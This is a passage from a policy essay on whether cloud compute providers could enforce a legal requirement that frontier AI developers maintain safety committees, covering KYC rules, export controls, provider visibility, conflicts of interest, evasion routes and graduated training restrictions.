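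According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Compute providers might comply just as rarely if nobody checked on them.

The next year, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, gave providers four roles, all of which would be useful for a safety committee rule:

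| Role | What the provider does | Use for a safety committee |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protects models and data from theft | Keeps a model from leaking before the committee has voted |
| Record keeping | Stores data on customers and their use of chips | Shows when a developer trained a model |
| Verification | Checks customers' identities and what they report | Confirms that the developer has a valid certificate |
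| Enforcement | Limits or ends access | Blocks training while a seat is empty |

They suggested that a provider could refuse to supply enough computing for a large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government or obtained approval. The government would need new legal powers for this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) extended the idea by making customer checks part of a "pause button" that governments could use to stop frontier training worldwide.

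### What governments have done with it

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have turned part of this into law. US cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to identify their foreign customers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) explains that they would also have had to report when those customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department could have restricted some customers' access, according to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. The rule would not have covered American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

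Cloud companies objected to the cost. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* reports some commenters' warnings that honest developers would move to foreign providers to avoid the checks. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025. That March, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still described the proposal as unfinished.

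Since then, Washington has focused on Chinese companies that rent American chips. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that export law generally covered shipping a chip to China but not renting it to a Chinese company from a data center in, say, Malaysia. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to give the Commerce Department power over such rentals, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate had not voted on the bill by the end of July. Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

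The department has also used its existing power over chip sales. Its January 2026 rule in the Federal Register lets companies apply to sell some advanced chips to China if the buyer screens its own customers. The seller must list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Sellers need a license to supply advanced chips for data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) said the aim was to keep companies from using remote access to get around limits on chip shipments.

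The November rule works much like Rule 10A-3. The department puts pressure on data centers, which need chips, to turn away certain customers based on where they are headquartered. A similar rule could use a test based on the customer's safety committee instead. Congress would have to pass a new law to allow this, since export controls don't govern an American data center's dealings with an American developer.

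### What a provider can see

A provider runs the machines but normally doesn't look at what its customers do on them. Customers insist on this because their data and models are valuable secrets. Heim and colleagues reviewed providers' privacy policies and interviewed six of them to find out what they could tell:

| Question | Can the provider answer it? |
|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Usually, with careful checks, though a customer can fake some details |
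| How many chips did it use, and for how long? | Yes, from billing records |
| Was it training a large model or running one for users? | Probably, from the number of chips, their power use and the traffic between them |
| Which model, training data or safety tests did it use? | Not without access to the customer's code and data |

The third answer is less certain than the first two. In one experiment, software identified ten types of AI model from chip data with 95 percent accuracy, but the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, and a real customer might disguise its work. Even at 95 percent accuracy, a provider that checked 1,000 jobs would misclassify about 50 and could report innocent customers to the government.

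In 2025, the Guardian reported that a unit of Israel's military was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it did not read the customer's content, but its own business records of storage and AI use supported parts of the story, and it disabled some of the unit's services. The records were useful once Microsoft knew what to look for, but it started its review only after the newspaper's report.

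A cloud provider can check a developer's safety committee much more easily than it can check a model. It needs a valid certificate and perhaps a list of members, neither of which reveals anything about the developer's code. The names of a large company's directors are usually public already. This weakens the privacy objection to customer checks, which *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes as an obstacle for cloud monitoring in general.

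But a cloud provider can't see whether the committee received the real test results, or whether the chief executive pressured it to approve a release. The provider would know even less about the committee's meetings than an exchange does, because a listed company has to publish some information about its board. The agency that issued the certificate would have to inspect the committee's records.

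### Which developers depend on a provider

The rule would affect developers very differently, because some rent their computing and others own it. Providers have also invested in several of their largest customers. This was roughly the position in 2025:

| Developer | Main sources of computing | Ties to providers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and others | Microsoft owned about 27% |
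| Anthropic | Rents from Amazon, Google and others | Google owned about 14%; Amazon had invested $8 billion |
| Google | Its own data centers and its own chips | Is itself a provider |
| Meta | Mostly its own data centers | Rents some capacity |
| xAI | Largely its own data centers in Memphis | Later became part of SpaceX |

The ownership figures have probably changed, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised a lot of money since then. Both were also planning data centers of their own. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, but the leases in its IPO filing a year later suggest that it will depend on other companies for years.

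A rule that covered only rented computing would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic but largely miss Google, Meta and xAI, which mostly use their own data centers. That would be unfair and would reward developers for buying their own chips. Heim and colleagues wanted the rules to cover companies that use their own data centers too. But Google's cloud division would then be responsible for cutting off Google's AI researchers, and both answer to the same chief executive.

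Exchanges have a small version of this problem, since the parent companies of Nasdaq and the NYSE list their shares on their own exchanges. The SEC requires extra reports on how each exchange monitors its parent. Reports would not be enough for Google's data centers. The agency would need its own inspectors and the power to order a halt, which would make the system very similar to licensing.

### A bigger conflict of interest than an exchange has

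When Nasdaq delists a company, it risks its reputation with other companies but loses little in fees. A compute provider would lose much more revenue by cutting off a large AI developer. In November 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years, or about $5.4 billion a year. That is about eleven times what Intercontinental Exchange, the NYSE's parent, earned from all its listings in 2025.

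A provider's shares in its customer can matter even more. Microsoft valued its stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion in October 2025. If a halt in training reduced OpenAI's value by 1 percent, Microsoft would lose about $1.35 billion on paper, on top of any lost sales. Heim and colleagues warned that closely linked companies have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", since both gain from rapid progress in AI.

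Providers could also be too strict. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models that compete with their customers' models. If Google could decide for itself that Anthropic's committee was inadequate, it could stop Anthropic's training just before releasing its own new model. Nasdaq has no comparable reason to hurt a listed company.

The best solution is for the government agency, not the cloud provider, to judge the committee and order any restriction. The provider would have to carry out the order within, say, 24 hours. This would also reduce the constitutional risk of letting a private company shut down another business without a government decision.

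Congress could also remove much of the provider's financial conflict of interest by requiring the developer to keep paying for chips it was not allowed to use. Large contracts often already commit customers to pay for unused capacity. If a developer rented 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a 30-day halt would cost it $144 million in rent for idle chips, and the provider would lose no revenue. The provider might still want to protect the value of its shares in the developer, so the agency would need to check that the chips were idle.

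### Splitting the work, building and moving abroad

Bank customers sometimes break a large payment into smaller ones to stay below the reporting limit, which is called structuring. A developer could similarly split a training run between cloud providers. In the earlier example, if it rented 50,000 chips from each of two providers, each provider would record 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that one provider's billing records don't show what a customer does elsewhere.

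Splitting a training run among cloud providers is getting easier. Developers still prefer to put their chips in large clusters, but newer methods let them train a model on hardware in many places. Egan and Heim suggested that providers share information about customers who might be splitting their work, although antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell one another. Providers could avoid that problem by reporting to the agency instead, which could add up each customer's total use.

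A limit on the number of chips rented from one provider at a time would also help. If the limit were 20,000, a developer would need at least six providers to rent 100,000 chips without reaching it. Few companies can supply even 20,000 chips, and a well-known developer would have trouble hiding so many contracts from its employees, lenders and auditors.

A rich developer could avoid cloud providers by building its own data center. xAI said it set up its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. Another developer might do the same if it expected a long committee dispute. Congress could close this route by requiring a certificate for buying large numbers of chips as well as renting them. That would work for developers that buy from Nvidia, the leading supplier, but less well for Google, which designs its own chips.

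Developers could also rent computing power abroad. *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, by the Georgetown University research center CSET, warned in response to the 2024 proposal that foreign providers were outside the department's jurisdiction. But the department can attach conditions to the sale of chips to them, since most of the best chips come from American companies. The November 2026 rule requires licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, partly to keep chips from ending up in China. It excludes many sales to users with American headquarters, however, so it would do little to stop an American developer from training in Malaysia. A safety committee law would need to apply to the developer wherever it rented.

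### Stopping training without cutting off users

A cloud provider could end a developer's service quickly, but doing so would be extremely harmful. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, with about a day's notice, because of violent posts after the attack on the US Capitol. Parler was offline for about five weeks, and a federal judge refused to make Amazon restore the service. Cutting off a frontier developer could do more harm than depriving Parler's users of a place to post, because the developer's business customers could lose essential software overnight.

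A provider can do much less than that. Heim and colleagues mention stopping a particular job, reducing the number of chips or slowing access. For a safety committee, the restrictions could increase gradually:

| Restriction | Effect on the developer | Effect on existing users |
|---|---|---|
| Formal warning | Has to explain the vacancy | None |
| No additional chips | Can't expand | Slower service if demand grows |
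| No large training runs | Next model comes later | None at first |
| Fewer chips | Loses some of its capacity | Slower service |
| End of service | Most of its business stops | Lose access |

Blocking large training runs looks like the best penalty for an empty seat, and it would not require the provider to interrupt service to any customer. A 30-day block would cost the developer $744 million, made up of $600 million, the same as the license suspension in the earlier example, and $144 million in rent for idle chips. At the same odds of detection and action, the expected loss would be about $335 million, well above the cost of complying.

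However, the block has a serious weakness, because the developer may already have finished training its next model. In the 2025 example, a member of Anthropic's committee resigned on August 1, so a block would have started on August 31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on September 29. If Anthropic had finished training the model by the end of August, the block would not have delayed it.

The provider would also have trouble stopping the release. It can count the chips a developer uses to serve customers, but it generally can't tell which model is running on them without looking at the developer's code. The big cloud companies know which models they sell in their own online catalogs, and the agency could order them not to add a new one, but the developer could still offer the model on its own website using chips it already rents. The agency would find out quickly because a release is public, but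 it would then have to threaten to cut off chips that also serve existing users.

Training is also sometimes hard to distinguish from serving customers. Developers now partly train models by having them attempt many tasks and rewarding good results, and generating those attempts looks a lot like answering customers' questions. A developer can also get better answers from an existing model by letting it use more computing for each question. Blocking large training runs would therefore slow a company down, but its products could still become more capable.

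### Supervising the providers

Compute providers do very well on one of the six tests for a gatekeeper, which is how much the developer needs what the gatekeeper controls, at least if the developer rents its compute. Anthropic could replace the Pentagon as a customer much more easily than it could replace its data centers. Providers could also act within hours, and they have a useful range of penalties. They are less able to detect whether a committee works, and the most effective penalty against an unauthorized release would hurt more users than any other.

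Supervision is currently the weakest point. Stock exchanges answer to the SEC, but no agency supervises cloud companies in a similar way. Heim and colleagues recommended investigations and spot checks, and said that the government might need to license cloud providers. In that case, the government would have to set up a regulator for these companies before relying on them to enforce the committee requirement.

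Congress could avoid some of this work by creating a licensing agency for frontier models. The agency could inspect the safety committees and decide on penalties, and cloud providers would only have to carry out its orders. A developer might ignore a suspended license and fight a long court case, but it could not continue a large training run on rented chips once the provider turned them off.
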